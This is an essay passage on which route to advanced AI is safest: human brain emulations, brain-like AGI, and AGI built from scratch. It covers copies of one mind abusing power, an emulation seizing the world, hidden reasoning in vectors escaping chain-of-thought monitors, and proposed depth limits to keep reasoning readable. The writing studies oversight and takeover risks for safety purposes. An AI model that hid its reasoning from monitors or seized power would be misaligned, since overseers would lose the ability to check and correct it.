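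Human faults would be more dangerous in an AI that can be copied. If one person in 100 would abuse great power, a thousand different officials would include about ten such people, and the other 990 could restrain them. But with a thousand copies of one official, there would be a 1% chance that all of them would abuse their power, leaving none to restrain the others.

Trust in the original person may not apply to the copy for long, either. Carlsmith imagines people getting to know an emulation well and then giving it the equivalent of an intelligence-enhancing drug just as they put it in charge, so their tests would no longer describe the mind they had put in charge.

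One large advantage of a human-like AI is that people have thousands of years of experience with human motives. Courts, audits and elections exist because we know roughly how people misbehave and what deters them. An AI with no fear of prison and no wish for a good reputation would need different restraints, which nobody has had long to test.

### Which route would be safest

According to Eth, Bostrom thought that brain-like AGI would be the most dangerous of the main routes. It would be messier than a system programmed from scratch, and so harder to align with any chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that comes with a copy of a whole person. Eth agrees and draws a J-shaped curve in which safety falls as designs become more like the brain, then rises steeply for full emulation.

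Bostrom and Eth disagreed about whether it would be safer to develop emulations or AGI from scratch first. Bostrom leaned towards AGI. He reasoned that it would eventually be more powerful than emulations, so people would have to survive its arrival anyway, and starting with emulations would add another dangerous transition. Eth replied that emulations could make the later transition to AGI safer. People could choose intelligent and ethical volunteers, screen the copies with ordinary psychology and run them fast enough to do years of safety research in weeks. He also thought an early emulation would be unlikely to seize the world, since none of the billions of existing human minds has done so.

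Let d be the risk of disaster if AGI from scratch comes first, e the risk from introducing emulations, and d′ the risk from the later AGI if emulations help to build it. Eth's order is safer if

(1 − e)(1 − d′) > 1 − d

If d is 20% and e is 5%, d′ has to be below about 16% for emulations to improve the odds. If emulations cut d′ to 10%, the chance of getting through is 85.5%, compared with 80% without them.

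But the attempt to build emulations might produce brain-like AGI instead. If brain-like AGI carried a 40% risk of disaster, a 22% chance of producing it would be enough to cancel the whole benefit. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Eth supports emulation research only if it doesn't make brain-like AGI more likely to arrive first. He also concedes that employers might copy the most profitable workers rather than the most ethical ones, and that fierce competition could lead firms to neglect safety.

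Critics in 2026 argued that emulation research would not help during the arrival of AGI. They expect AGI to come first and think a human emulation would then take at least another year or so, even with AI doing the research. Early emulations might run at no more than about five times human speed, far short of the thousandfold speed that Eth took from Hanson. A copy that learned even slightly wrongly would also be hard to trust with anything important.

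Others argued in the same period that emulation research would do harm. AI companies could use what researchers learned about parts of the brain long before anyone could copy a whole person. If modellers filled the remaining gaps with machine learning, the resulting system would be capable but less and less human. This is a reasonable worry if AI developers still have important things to learn from the brain. But today's leading systems became very capable with little recent help from neuroscience, so both the harm and the benefit of emulation research look smaller than they did in 2017.

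Those systems also weaken Eth's ranking because they have no clear place on his curve. He saw being cleaner than a brain as an advantage of AGI from scratch, but a large language model is messy like a brain-like AGI, since nobody designed its weights in detail. Whatever compassion it has comes from text and later training instead of from a copied person.

### Building in human social drives

Byrnes has proposed making brain-like AGI safer by working out the innate drives behind human kindness and building them in. A designer could keep something like compassion and leave out envy or the wish for revenge. The built-in drives would give the AGI a reason to care about what it learned of human morality, which being raised among people wouldn't provide by itself.

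The brain's steering subsystem contains no concept of a friend or of sadness, so researchers need to explain how it could reward someone for comforting a sad friend. Byrnes suggests that when people think about another person's feelings, they briefly and faintly feel them too, and that innate circuits can detect this and respond. Neuroscientists would have to find those circuits and work out what they do. Byrnes has argued that maps of the brain's wiring would help, so these maps may be an exception to the case against emulation research.

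Even if they succeeded, kindness might be hard to separate from the other drives, because anger at a bully and concern for the victim could share much of the same machinery. The drives also evolved in people who spent their childhood among equals, whereas an AGI might be able to copy itself and think faster than everyone around it. Some humans turn out cruel despite a normal upbringing. The proposal would probably improve the odds for brain-like AGI, but companies that train language models have no obvious place to put such drives.

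### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers are more likely to catch bad motives in either kind of AI if they can read its reasoning. Korbak and his colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers measure how well a model's chain of thought reveals what it is doing, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Pachocki hopes to combine reading the chain of thought with monitors that directly access activity inside the network. This could catch some reasoning that a model never writes down, though researchers would still have to interpret the activity.

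Another proposal is for companies to disclose how much computation their architecture allows between readable points. They could use Redwood Research's measure of depth, which is about 8,600 for the 100-layer model in the earlier example. Sending each token through all the layers twice would raise the depth to about 17,200, and four times to about 34,400. A limit of 20,000 would therefore allow two passes but not four, and would also rule out any long stretch of reasoning in vectors.

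Outsiders would learn more from such a figure than from OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4, whose depth is secret. But depth measures only what a design permits, and better pretraining can let a model do more within the same number of steps. Companies would therefore also need to publish how well their models solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

The cost of keeping an AI's reasoning readable is uncertain. If looping saves 7% to 18% of training costs, a company that gives it up pays about 8% to 22% more than a rival that uses it, which a cautious company might accept. If looping saves 50% to 90%, as some studies found, the company would pay two to ten times as much, and few could afford to give up looping unless their rivals did too.

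A company may also abandon readable reasoning because it thinks its rivals already have. According to the commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings about Astra's design that might have started a race to the bottom. A shared limit on depth would reduce that pressure if companies believed others were keeping to it. Checking a model's depth would be far easier than checking its motives, because an auditor with access to the architecture could calculate the depth with simple arithmetic.
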